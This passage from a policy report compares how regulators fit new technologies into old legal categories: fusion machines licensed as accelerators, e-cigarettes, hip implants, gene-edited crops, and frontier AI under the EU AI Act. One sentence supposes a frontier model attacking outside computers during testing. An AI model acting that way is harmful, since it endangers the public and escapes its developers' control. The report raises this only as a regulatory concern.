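SPARC, Commonwealth's experimental machine in Massachusetts, should provide some of the missing evidence, especially on handling tritium, but it will provide much less on how a power plant ages. Mumgaard said it would produce about 100 megawatts of fusion heat for about 10 seconds at a time. ARC would produce as much heat as one of these pulses in two and a half seconds, so SPARC would need about 35,000 pulses to match a day of ARC's operation.

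## The first fusion licences and the choices of other countries

State regulators have started licensing fusion machines without waiting for evidence from SPARC. Between the commissioners' vote in 2023 and November 2026, Agreement States licensed at least five:

| Machine | State | Licensed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris (Helion) | Washington | July 2024 | Prototype meant to demonstrate electricity from fusion |
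| SPARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) | Massachusetts | October 2024 | Experiment meant to show net energy |
| Orion (Helion) | Washington | June 2026 | 50-megawatt power plant |
| Project Infinity, first phase (Type One Energy) | Tennessee | August 2026 | Prototype for a later power plant |
| Demonstration System (Pacific Fusion) | New Mexico | November 2026 | Energy demonstration and weapons-related research |

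Only Orion is a power plant, and on that basis Helion (2026) called itself the first company in the world to hold the licences such a plant needs. Eleven weeks later, Tennessee said it had issued the first licence from any state under rules written specifically for fusion machines (*Tennessee Announces First License for Commercial Fusion*, reprinted by Type One Energy). The claims can both be true because Washington licensed Orion under its general radiation rules.

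### Tennessee's rules and the Type One licence

Tennessee's rules took effect on 9 June 2026 and cover both fusion machines and fusion-related activities, according to World Nuclear News. Applicants pay $50,000 with their initial filing (ExchangeMonitor, *Tennessee becomes ‘first state’ to implement nuclear fusion regulations*, 2026). The requirements include staff training, safety committees and radiological oversight, according to a summary posted on an industry forum (Marlin, *Tennessee fusion regulations take effect*, 2026).

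The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fast Fusion Fact Sheet* gives the state's definition of a fusion machine alongside the federal one. Tennessee's definition closely follows that of Congress but adds "elements" and "isotopes" to the products a machine may capture and use. The NRC wants every state to use an essentially identical definition, so Tennessee may have to edit its new rule once the federal rule is final, even though the difference looks harmless.

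Type One Energy (2026) announced its application on 29 January, more than four months before the rules took effect, and the state issued the licence on 31 August, seven months after the announcement. A lot of work preceded the application. Christofer Mowry, the company's chief executive, said the company had been sharing design information since February 2024 with the state and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that owns the site (Nuclear Engineering International).

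The licence lets Type One break ground on the first phase of its project at TVA's Bull Run site, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026). The company plans to start with Infinity One, a prototype stellarator, which confines plasma with twisted magnetic fields. Infinity Two, a 400-megawatt power plant, would follow.

Infinity Two, the planned power plant, will probably need an amendment to the licence or a licence of its own, and that review will be the harder one. Friedman (2026), in *Tennessee approves license for nuclear fusion facility in Clinton*, describes a permit for a research and development facility and treats the power plant as a second phase that the company hopes to build. Mowry also called the licence "initial", though the state's headline refers to "fusion machines" in the plural, which might suggest wider coverage.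 Infinity One should produce its first plasma in 2029, while Infinity Two was still in conceptual design, with construction possible from 2028 and startup planned for 2034 (Nuclear Engineering International). It would be hard to set a sensible tritium limit for a plant at that stage. Friedman reports no tritium limit or other condition for the first phase.

### The licences in Washington, Massachusetts and New Mexico

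Orion has two licences from Washington's Department of Health, one for radioactive materials and one for radioactive air emissions. *Chelan PUD Commissioners Briefing* (Wood, Martell and Montemarano, 2025), which three department officials gave to the local utility a year earlier, explains the process. Such approvals set the permitted quantity of each radioactive substance, limit emissions and public doses, and specify the environmental monitoring. The operator also registers the machine with the section that oversees dental and veterinary X-ray equipment, and submits its shielding plans for review. The county has 20 days to comment before the department issues a licence, and its comments may lead to a public hearing. Inspectors visit before startup and then about once a year.

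Helion began building at Orion in July 2025, eleven months before it had either licence. It finished the assembly and office buildings and started earthwork for the generator building, then said the licences allowed it to go ahead with that building. The federal materials category involves no construction permit, but Washington's air rules seem to provide a partial substitute at the state level. The application under those rules is called a notice of construction, and the department decides within 60 days of receiving all the information it needs, according to the Washington Governor's Office for Regulatory Innovation and Assistance's *Radioactive Air Emissions Facility Approval to Construct*.

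The licences concern radiation safety and do not depend on whether Orion will generate power. Helion has promised Microsoft electricity from the plant by 2028, a date that Nuclear Engineering International calls highly improbable. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, said in 2014 that the company could have a fusion reactor running in three years. John Slough, a co-founder who left in 2018, has argued that the company glosses over how hard it is to keep its plasma stable as temperature and pressure rise. In Helion's favour, Polaris has run on deuterium and tritium and has passed 150 million degrees Celsius. If Orion underperforms, it will make fewer neutrons and less tritium than planned, so the technical doubts matter more to Microsoft and the investors than to people living nearby.

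SPARC's Massachusetts licence lets Commonwealth Fusion process, use and store radioactive materials at its Devens site (Worcester Business Journal, *Commonwealth Fusion in Devens receives state license to store radioactive materials*, 2024). The NRC had no fusion guidance at the time, so the application drew on the agency's guidance for accelerators that produce radioactive material.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems has told state regulators that this licence will become the "de facto" template for ARC, the power plant it plans in Virginia for the early 2030s. ARC will need a licence from Virginia. SPARC and ARC share 13 of 17 subsystems, so the company could reuse much of the application, including descriptions of equipment and procedures, but not the limits on tritium and activation, because ARC would run for far longer. SPARC had also not yet produced net energy when *Why CFS is confident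 we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) made the company's case that it would.

Pacific Fusion holds the first licence that New Mexico has given a private fusion company. The licence allows it to possess and use tritium at a $1 billion campus in Albuquerque. According to World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion secures key licence for New Mexico campus* (2026), the company will use small amounts of tritium in a closed system and send its waste out of state. It broke ground three months before it received the licence. Its machine is designed to release more than 100 megajoules in a burst, which would also make it useful for maintaining the US nuclear stockpile without explosive tests.

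### The federal rule and its critics

All five licences came before the NRC's final rule. Until that rule is issued, the agency and the states will license fusion case by case, using precedents from accelerators and other radiation machines, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Fusion Energy Regulation in the United States* (2026). Once the rule is issued, states will have to align their programmes with it.

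The comment period closed on 27 May 2026. In *Fusion energy poised for simpler U.S. review*, Axios expected a final rule as soon as that autumn, but the Clean Air Task Force expected it in 2027, the year of the statutory deadline. In September, Nuclear Newswire still described the rule as proposed.

The Fusion Industry Association wrote in its comment that the rule leaves fusion "permanently and completely separated" from fission regulation. That overstates the change, since a later Commission could apparently still use the reactor class for fusion. Andrew Holland, the association's chief executive, told Axios that companies "will not have to go through the NRC at all", which is true only in Agreement States. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, welcomed fusion's momentum but said it would demand strong safety and health protections.

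The most detailed criticism came from a supporter. The Breakthrough Institute had found fault with all three of the staff's options in 2023. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Fusion Framework*, it calls Part 30 the most sensible near-term choice, but a foundation and not a final framework. It wants the NRC to deal with four problems first:

- Fixed thresholds for tritium accounting are a poor fit for fusion's fuel cycle.
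- The interim route for fusion waste would arrive before the NRC has rewritten its general rules on low-level waste.
- The rule is largely silent on safeguards, although the technology has "significant proliferation potential".
- Fusion plants could do without an emergency plan if the projected dose is below 1 rem, a significant departure from a rule the NRC has proposed for fission, known as Part 57.

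On the last point, the institute suggests that even a simple plan for every plant would be more consistent. There is a good case for this. According to the Clean Air Task Force, a plant needs either a dose calculation or a plan if it has more than 20,000 curies of unsealed tritium, about 2 grams. The smallest stock that developers expect for a commercial plant is 250 times that amount, so safety would depend heavily on the calculation, and a short plan would protect against an error in it with little effort. The 1 rem test is also not the upper limit that the ACRS wanted, since a plant that fails it can still get a licence if it has a plan.

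The institute also worries about timing, because the NRC will first finish several broader rules under the 2025 executive order, and their provisions will carry over to fusion.

### State capacity and the way back to the NRC

Nuclear News' *Helion secures new licenses from Washington* (2026) says the 2023 decision left each Agreement State to work out how to regulate fusion. Washington is among the better prepared. It has regulated radioactive materials since 1966, monitors the cleanup of the Hanford plutonium site and has worked with Helion since 2018. The Washington State Department of Health's *Fusion in Washington* describes a workgroup of the department's licensing, inspection and emergency staff, and says the department takes its own radiation measurements around fusion sites instead of relying on the operator's.

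State licensing programmes can be short of money. The Washington State Department of Health raised its licence fees in October 2024 after finding that its radioactive materials programme did not bring in enough revenue, according to its *Radioactive Material Licenses Fees Rule Revision*. Tennessee's $50,000 fee would pay for about 325 hours of review at the NRC's reduced rate for advanced reactors, or 148 at the standard rate. These figures are only a rough guide to what a state can afford, because state staff probably cost less and the state may have other income from licensees.

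According to the Clean Air Task Force, reviewers concentrate on the applicant's processes, programmes and controls, and do not independently confirm the machine's design basis. This lighter review needs fewer people, so a state radiation office can manage it, but it relies more on the developer's own calculations. A state that wants more assurance can attach conditions to the licence, provided it has someone who knows which conditions to require.

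States also compete for these companies. When Tennessee's rules took effect, David Salyers, who runs the department that issues the licences, said they made Tennessee "the most responsive state" to nuclear companies. Friedman reports that the state also offers such companies tax breaks and grants. New Mexico's environment secretary, James Kenney, linked Pacific Fusion's licence to well-paid jobs. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. A state environment department that recruits fusion companies is in a similar position, though none of this shows that either review was lax. The main protection is the NRC, which periodically reviews state programmes and can suspend or end an agreement to protect public health and safety.

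A state can also return regulation of fusion to the NRC if its governor asks the NRC to withdraw the agreement. The state would usually give up oversight of its hospitals, laboratories and factories too, because the same agreement covers them. States don't have to take on every kind of material, so a governor might negotiate a narrower agreement that left fusion out, as Commissioner Crowell seems to have had in mind in 2023. It is unclear how easily that would work for a single type of machine. A state would also be most likely to hand back a plant that had become hard to oversee, and the NRC, which expects to license few fusion machines itself, might have little experience with fusion plants in operation.

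### Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan

Britain's Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion energy facilities from the nuclear site licence that fission plants need. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates most workplaces, oversees their safety, and the environmental regulators oversee discharges and waste. As in the United States, there is no tritium limit above which a fusion plant becomes a nuclear site. The British exemption is harder to reverse, because a regulator cannot undo it by writing a new rule. Britain also leaves oversight to established national regulators, so a developer cannot choose between dozens of licensing offices.

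Canada's regulations on major nuclear facilities, by contrast, put a "fission or fusion reactor" in a single class, Class IA, whose operators need separate licences to prepare a site, build and operate. The regulator can still adjust its requirements to the hazard, so fusion and fission reactors need not face identical ones. Axios reported in 2026 that Canadian regulators were moving towards treating fusion differently.

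The choice has more political weight in Germany, because the Atomic Energy Act bars new commercial fission plants. The federal government's fusion action plan of October 2025 favoured regulating fusion under radiation protection law, under which the Wendelstein 7-X stellarator already operates. In Japan, a government task force recommended in 2025 that fusion should start under the law on radioisotopes and radiation generators, which already covers the country's large JT-60SA tokamak. In both countries, as in the United States, officials favoured regulating power plants under a regime that had worked for experiments.

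The agreement among these governments is weaker evidence than it looks, because they relied on much the same physics and the same few experiments, and all of them want a fusion industry. Canada is the most useful comparison because it could show whether developers face longer delays when fusion plants are classed as reactors, but it has no fusion power plant yet.

### What cannot be known without operating plants

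No fusion machine in the United States sells electricity, and Washington State's health department acknowledges that no historical data exist on public radiation exposure from commercial fusion. Many developers design for public exposure of no more than 10 millirem a year, a tenth of the state's limit. No one knows whether a plant can stay within that level through years of maintenance and ageing seals, or whether one inspection a year would catch a slow tritium leak.

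It is equally uncertain how much time the accelerator category has saved. Annie Kritcher, chief scientist of the fusion company Inertia, told Axios that the new rule would speed up the company's plans, but Holland said in the same article that science and engineering were bigger obstacles than regulation. If Orion starts late because its plasma is unstable, a reactor licence might have added little delay for Helion. If the machine works and is waiting only for a grid connection, the lighter category will have saved much more time.

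## Three other disputed categories: e-cigarettes, hip implants and gene-edited crops

The accelerator category has no safety record yet at the scale of a power plant. Regulators and courts also put e-cigarettes, metal-on-metal hip implants and gene-edited crops into older legal classes, based on resemblances as debatable as fusion's to an accelerator. At least some of the results of those three decisions are known.

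*Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, describes several problems that technological change causes for existing law. It may be unclear whether an old rule applies to a new practice, or a rule may apply too widely or too narrowly because it was written with older technology in mind. Both problems arise in these cases.

### E-cigarettes and the source of their nicotine

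An e-cigarette heats a nicotine liquid into a vapour that the user inhales. NJOY had imported e-cigarettes since 2007. In April 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped one of its shipments because the agency considered the products an unapproved combination of a drug and a medical device. In that category, NJOY would have had to prove its product safe and effective before selling it. NJOY joined another importer's lawsuit against the FDA.

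The importers relied on the Supreme Court's 2000 decision in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*. The Court had reasoned that if cigarettes were drugs, the FDA would have to ban them as unsafe, which Congress clearly did not want. The agency therefore could not regulate tobacco products as drugs unless their sellers made therapeutic claims. In 2009 Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA separate powers over products "made or derived from tobacco".

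In *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with NJOY. The liquid in NJOY's e-cigarettes contained no tobacco leaf, but the majority held that it was a tobacco product because its nicotine came from tobacco plants and NJOY sold it for "smoking pleasure", not as a way to quit.

Judge Merrick Garland agreed with the result only because of the words "derived from" in the 2009 Act. He thought the majority had stretched the 2000 decision, which concerned products that contain tobacco. He noted that on NJOY's reading, even a syringe of injectable nicotine would be a tobacco product. The reason for keeping cigarettes out of the drug category did not apply either, since the FDA had approved nicotine gums and patches and thought an e-cigarette might also qualify. Garland left open what would happen if the FDA issued a regulation interpreting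 "derived from" differently.

The FDA had warned that losing the drug category would severely hamper its efforts to steer e-cigarettes towards less harmful forms. The majority replied that the Tobacco Control Act let the agency restrict sales and advertising and set product standards. But those powers did not yet apply to e-cigarettes, because the Act initially covered only cigarettes, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco, and the FDA had to issue a rule to extend it to anything else. FDA Law Blog's *Yes, e-cigarettes are Tobacco Products (Not Drugs/Devices)* (2010) pointed out that the agency had to choose between continuing to pursue the drug category and settling for the Act. The FDA settled for the Act, but its rule took effect only in August 2016.

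For more than five years, no federal agency reviewed e-cigarettes before they went on sale, and no federal law set a minimum age for buying them, though many states did. In the federal National Youth Tobacco Survey, 1.5 percent of high school students in 2011 reported using an e-cigarette in the past month. That figure rose to 16 percent by 2015, peaked at 27.5 percent in 2019 and fell to 7.8 percent by 2024.

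The peak came three years after the rule, so the gap in oversight can't fully explain it. Juul, a small device with a smoother and stronger dose of nicotine, went on sale in 2015, and sweet flavours attracted teenagers. The FDA also let companies keep selling existing products while it postponed the deadline for safety applications. A federal court eventually imposed a deadline, which fell in September 2020, and the agency authorised its first e-cigarette in October 2021. The FDA was responsible for its delays, but the category made their effects worse, because the e-cigarettes were already in shops, whereas a new drug stays off the market while its maker waits for a decision. The drug category would also have made adult smokers who wanted to switch wait.

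Some companies later began using nicotine made in a laboratory, which has the same effect on the user but fell outside the definition of a tobacco product because it is not "derived from" tobacco. Congress extended the definition to nicotine from any source in 2022. Under the 2010 ruling, the FDA still reviews a product as a drug or device if the company markets it for therapy.

### Hip implants and substantial equivalence

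A metal-on-metal hip implant has a metal ball that moves in a metal cup. The FDA put these implants in class III, its highest-risk class for medical devices. Under a 1976 statute, class III devices were supposed to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. Most moderate-risk devices and most AI medical devices take an easier route called 510(k). The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate, and can often do so with laboratory tests alone.

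Metal-on-metal hips went through 510(k) because of a temporary exception. High-risk (class III) device types that were on the market before the 1976 statute could use this easier route until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval. In 1990, Congress told the agency to set a schedule for ending the exception. In December 2012, 19 class III device types could still use 510(k).

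Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the ancestry of one implant, DePuy's ASR XL, through 95 devices over more than five decades. The ancestors included 52 different cup components and 15 heads and sleeves. Their 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* is quoted at length in Shoulder Arthritis' *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018).

Suppose a company was selling hip A in 1975, before the statute. The FDA clears hip B because it resembles A, then C because it resembles B, and D because it resembles C. Nobody has to compare D with A, so small differences can add up to a very different implant. If A never had a clinical trial, the FDA can clear B, C and D without one. A maker can also claim equivalence to parts of several earlier devices without showing that the parts work well together in a patient. Even a device that its maker has voluntarily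 recalled can serve as a predicate, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded.

Surgical meshes have similar ancestries. According to *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, the median mesh that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 had one cited predicate but 33 ancestors. Researchers call the gradual drift away from the original device "predicate creep". *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* reports that critics disagree over whether relying on flawed predicates discredits the whole process or only its use for high-risk or complex devices.

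The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical study. RAPS (2013), a society for regulatory professionals, dates the clearance to 2005, while Ardaugh and colleagues give July 2008. Two national registries, which record how long implants last, showed that it was failing early:

| Registry | ASR XL hips replaced or repaired within five years | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | About 13% | Less than a quarter of that rate for all hip replacements |
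| Australia | 9.3% | 3.4% for other conventional total hip replacements |

The Australian figures come from *Five-Year Results of the ASR XL Acetabular System*. The Australian registry first reported a high rate of repeat surgery in September 2008. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia the next year, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010. Patients needed further operations, and some had metal from the implant in their blood. DePuy faced nearly 10,000 lawsuits, and in 2013 its parent company, Johnson & Johnson, agreed to a settlement of about $2.5 billion.

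Ardaugh and colleagues thought a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, because the ASR's excess failures were visible in the Australian data after nine months, according to RAPS. A short or small trial could still have missed it. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports on a study of 193 high-risk devices that had gone through premarket approval. Maryam Mooghali of Yale and colleagues found that 35 percent of them later had a serious recall. The main trials behind such approvals followed patients for a median of only six to nine months.

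#### Did the easier route make devices less safe?

Zuckerman and colleagues (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, studied 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices the FDA thought could cause serious health problems or death. Of these devices, 80 (71 percent) had come through 510(k) and 21 through premarket approval. An FDA spokeswoman told Claims Journal (2011) that this was "not surprising", because most devices use 510(k). Zuckerman replied that no 510(k) device should have a high-risk recall, since the route is meant for low- and moderate-risk devices.

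The FDA was right that a share of recalls is a poor measure of the risk of each device. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed all 28,556 devices that reached the market through the two routes between 2008 and 2017. Of the devices with premarket approval, 5.2 percent had a recall in the most serious class, compared with 0.8 percent of 510(k) devices. After allowing for time on the market, the risk was 7.3 times as high for devices with premarket approval.

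Devices that go through premarket approval are riskier to begin with, so this does not show that the process makes them more dangerous. A pacemaker will probably have more serious recalls than a powered wheelchair, however carefully the FDA reviews it. Judging the exception for hips would require comparing similar high-risk devices under the two routes, and neither study makes that comparison. The ASR XL is only one implant, but it is more direct evidence about the exception, because the FDA had classed it as high-risk and then let it take the route for safer devices.

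There are other explanations for what went wrong. The implant's design was poor, and other hips that came through 510(k) lasted much longer. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, blamed legal loopholes and close ties between regulators and industry. The FDA also took more than two decades to do what Congress had asked in 1990, requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips only in 2016. The 510(k) route itself survived, although in 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, had recommended phasing it out.

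### Gene-edited crops and the European Court

A 2001 European Union directive requires developers of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) to get authorisation after a risk assessment, and to label and monitor their products. It exempts plants produced by certain kinds of mutagenesis, a way of changing a plant's DNA without inserting foreign genes. Traditionally, breeders did this by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. Newer tools such as CRISPR let them make a specific change at a chosen point in the DNA. The resulting plant may resemble a traditional mutant, but it was altered deliberately, as in older genetic engineering.

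Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations went to court over France's exemption for mutagenesis. They thought herbicide-resistant crops could harm health and the environment whether or not they contained foreign genes. The French court asked the EU's highest court how to read the directive.

In July 2018 the judges ruled that the exemption covered only techniques with a long safety record, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018). They reasoned that targeted editing could have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene and could produce new varieties far faster than the old methods, so exempting it would undermine the directive's precautionary purpose. The European Commission and all six governments that intervened had taken a different view, according to Sidley's *EU's Highest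 Court Rules on the Regulatory Framework* (2018).

The ruling classified plants by the technique used to alter them, not by the resulting change in their DNA. A gene-edited plant with one small deletion fell into the same category as plants carrying genes from bacteria, while a plant with many random mutations from radiation stayed exempt. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes Jansson, a plant scientist who had photographed a home-grown edited cabbage before and after the ruling. The plant had not changed, but it was now classed as a GMO. The judges had a reason to consider the technique, because it affects how many new varieties breeders can release and how much experience regulators have with them.

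#### The American comparison

The United States has no single biotechnology statute. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) checks whether engineered plants could be plant pests, and other agencies regulate pesticides and food safety. In 2020 the USDA exempted some plants that conventional breeding could have produced. Reviews under the new system averaged about 41 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). More than 200 biotech crops went through that system in four years, according to the American Society of Plant Biologists' *Policy Update*.

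The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that the lighter treatment would let most engineered and edited plants escape oversight. A grain traders' association feared it would disrupt exports. In December 2024 a federal court struck the rule down, partly because the USDA had not analysed conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption (Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*). Plants that the agency had already exempted stayed exempt.

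The USDA then went back to its older rules, which cover engineered organisms that contain genetic material from a plant pest or are likely to be pests themselves. The rules don't cover an edited plant that meets neither condition. In May 2026, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the USDA said it had seen no material difference in risk between engineered and conventional plants and was exploring other frameworks.

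The number of crops Europe lost because of the 2018 ruling is hard to estimate. When the European Parliament approved a reform in June 2026, it pointed to low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize that were on sale or well advanced elsewhere (Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*). The American total of 200 is a poor measure of the loss, since it includes more than edited crops, and a plant that passes review may never reach a shop. Europeans had also resisted genetically modified food for decades before the ruling, so farmers and supermarkets might have been wary of edited crops even if the judges had exempted them.

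#### Two categories for edited plants

The EU's reform puts edited plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once authorities verify that a plant qualifies, they treat it much like a conventional one. Plants with more extensive changes go into category 2 and remain under the GMO rules, with some adaptations. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, however small the edit. That exclusion partly addresses the concern that led the French farmers to sue.

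This is a hybrid option similar to the one the NRC's commissioners rejected for fusion. It should be easier to apply to plants, because a breeder can sequence a plant and count the genetic changes before asking for its category, whereas accident doses are hard to estimate early in a fusion design. The EU also has a procedure for confirming a plant's category, which would reduce the kind of uncertainty that fusion companies complained about.

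The reform has not ended the dispute. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that it offers no new route for edited farm animals or microorganisms, and that concerns about patents remain. GMWatch, a group opposed to GMOs, calls the reform "deregulation" in its *Review 606* and describes continuing battles over it. The European Commission says the new rules will apply from 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the old GMO rules until then.

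### How long the mistakes lasted

If the changes to these categories count as corrections, they all came slowly:

| Technology | Starting point | Correction in force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-cigarettes | Appeals court ruling, 2010 | FDA rule, 2016 | Nearly 6 years |
| Metal-on-metal hips | Congress's instruction to the FDA, 1990 | FDA order, 2016 | About 26 years |
| Gene-edited crops in the EU | Court ruling, 2018 | New regulation, 2028 | Nearly 10 years |

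Slow correction did the most damage with hip implants, because surgeons had implanted them in thousands of people before the failures were widely known, and a recall could not undo the operations. A fusion regulator is in a better position because it will have only a few plants to watch at first, and it can add licence conditions or stop a machine. That advantage would shrink if companies mass-produced fusion machines, as Helion hopes to, and regulators approved each new version because it resembled the last. Commonwealth Fusion Systems already plans to use its SPARC licence as a template for a power plant, but unlike a 510(k) applicant, it cannot get a licence just by showing that the two machines are similar.

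## Frontier AI as a product

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems largely as goods placed on a market, using procedures the EU had developed for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The United States has no equivalent statute. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by chatbots, US judges are working out whether a chatbot counts as a product.

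### From essential requirements to the CE mark

A company that wants to sell a lawnmower in the EU goes through five steps:

1. **Essential requirements.** Legislators state in broad terms what the product must achieve. A mower, for example, must protect its user from the moving blade.
2. **Technical standards.** The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, turn the requirement into measurements and tests, such as how quickly the blade must stop.
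3. **Conformity assessment.** The manufacturer checks the design against the requirements and compiles a technical file. For riskier products, a notified body (an independent testing organisation that a national authority has approved) must check it too.
4. **CE mark.** The manufacturer signs a declaration that the product complies and attaches the mark.
5. **Market surveillance.** National authorities inspect goods on sale, and can demand the technical file or order a recall.

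Following a standard is voluntary but brings a legal benefit. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished AI standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then get a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume they meet the requirements it covers unless there is evidence that they don't.

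Most products need no official approval, so treating frontier AI as a product regulates it much more lightly than a reactor licence would. It is also lighter in one respect than the materials licence for a fusion machine, because an official still has to grant that licence.

### High-risk systems and their intended purpose

The AI Act bans a few practices and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It applies the full product procedure only to "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that kind of product needs third-party assessment. Software that reads medical scans is a typical example. A system can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and emotion recognition.

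The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, write instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. Only listed biometric systems may need to be assessed by a notified body.

The procedure works reasonably well for a tool that ranks job applicants. Its provider knows who will use it and on what data, can measure how often it wrongly rejects good candidates, and can tell the recruiter what to check. The same frontier model may be used to rank applicants, explain drug doses and write software. Its developer can't measure one error rate for all these uses, or describe the right human oversight without knowing who will oversee the model.

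The Commission has tried to deal with this in draft guidelines, which the law firm Paul, Weiss summarises in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Under the draft, the provider of a multi-purpose system can stay out of the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all its materials. A general ban in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing or the programming examples show the system screening applicants. An AI agent counts as one system, so its provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting it into harmless parts.

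If another company then adapts the model for recruitment, that company may become the provider and take on all the duties, even though it may know little about how the developer trained the model. The developer must normally help by handing over documentation, explaining known failures and giving technical access. But it doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. This exclusion keeps the developer out of the high-risk class, but it can leave the next company without the information it needs to comply.

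Legislators added a separate chapter to the Act for general-purpose models, with duties that do not depend on a particular use.

### Is product safety the right frame?

The product frame works at scale because companies can put thousands of AI systems on sale without waiting for an agency to review each one, and one set of rules covers the whole EU market. The frame also suits AI inside a physical product. If a lift's door sensor uses machine learning, the lift's manufacturer can assess the sensor and the lift together. The EU's legislators defend the Act by arguing that its requirements deal with hazards specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complement the rules for each product.

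Critics have focused on who writes the standards. The Commission faced questions about the transparency of the standards bodies and the range of experts on their AI committee, and a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, followed. Engineers can agree on how quickly a machine's blade must stop, but how much unequal treatment a hiring system may produce is partly a political question. A standards committee is poorly suited to decide it because its members are not accountable to voters.

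For frontier AI, timing is a bigger problem. Product law applies mainly once someone places a system on the market or puts it into service, and the AI Act exempts most research and testing before then. Unlike a lawnmower that is still being designed, a powerful model could harm the public before its release, if thieves copied it or if it attacked outside computers during a test. Product safety is a sensible category for many applications built on frontier models, but its rules start to apply late in the development of the models themselves.

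### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the first deadline and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
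| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators explained that the standards and many of the national authorities meant to enforce the Act were not ready on time. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start even if the standards are delayed again.

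A further concession exempts systems already on the market at the new dates from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, and lets providers keep selling new copies of the same type and model. A recruitment tool built on a frozen model could therefore stay exempt for years. Developers of frontier models change their products more often, so they would probably lose the exemption sooner.

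#### The ban on "nudification" apps

The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It has applied since 2 December 2026. An app designed for this purpose is illegal. So is a general image generator if two conditions hold:

- users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical modification;
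- the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

Suitable measures include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse and checking its output. A company that uses an image generator breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such material.

The second part of the ban departs from the Act's usual approach because a provider can break it without intending its system for the forbidden use. Compliance depends on what people can foreseeably do with the system and how well the provider prevents it. Legislators could use the same test for other dangerous capabilities of general-purpose systems. It would be harder to apply to help with cyberattacks, for example, because a harmful request can look much like a legitimate one.

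#### Machinery, medical devices and the AI Office

Legislators moved machinery out of the AI Act's high-risk procedure. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Aviation already had its own rules, and the Omnibus only extended the Commission's duty to take the AI requirements into account when it writes those rules.

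The Commission had proposed similar treatment for medical devices in December 2025. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* notes that the plan would have exempted AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements, though the Commission could have added specific rules later. Parliament and the Council rejected the change in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, so the devices remain fully under the Act. The wider reform of the device rules is still in progress, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote on it in December.

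The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where other product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that it can lift duplicate duties. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger someone.

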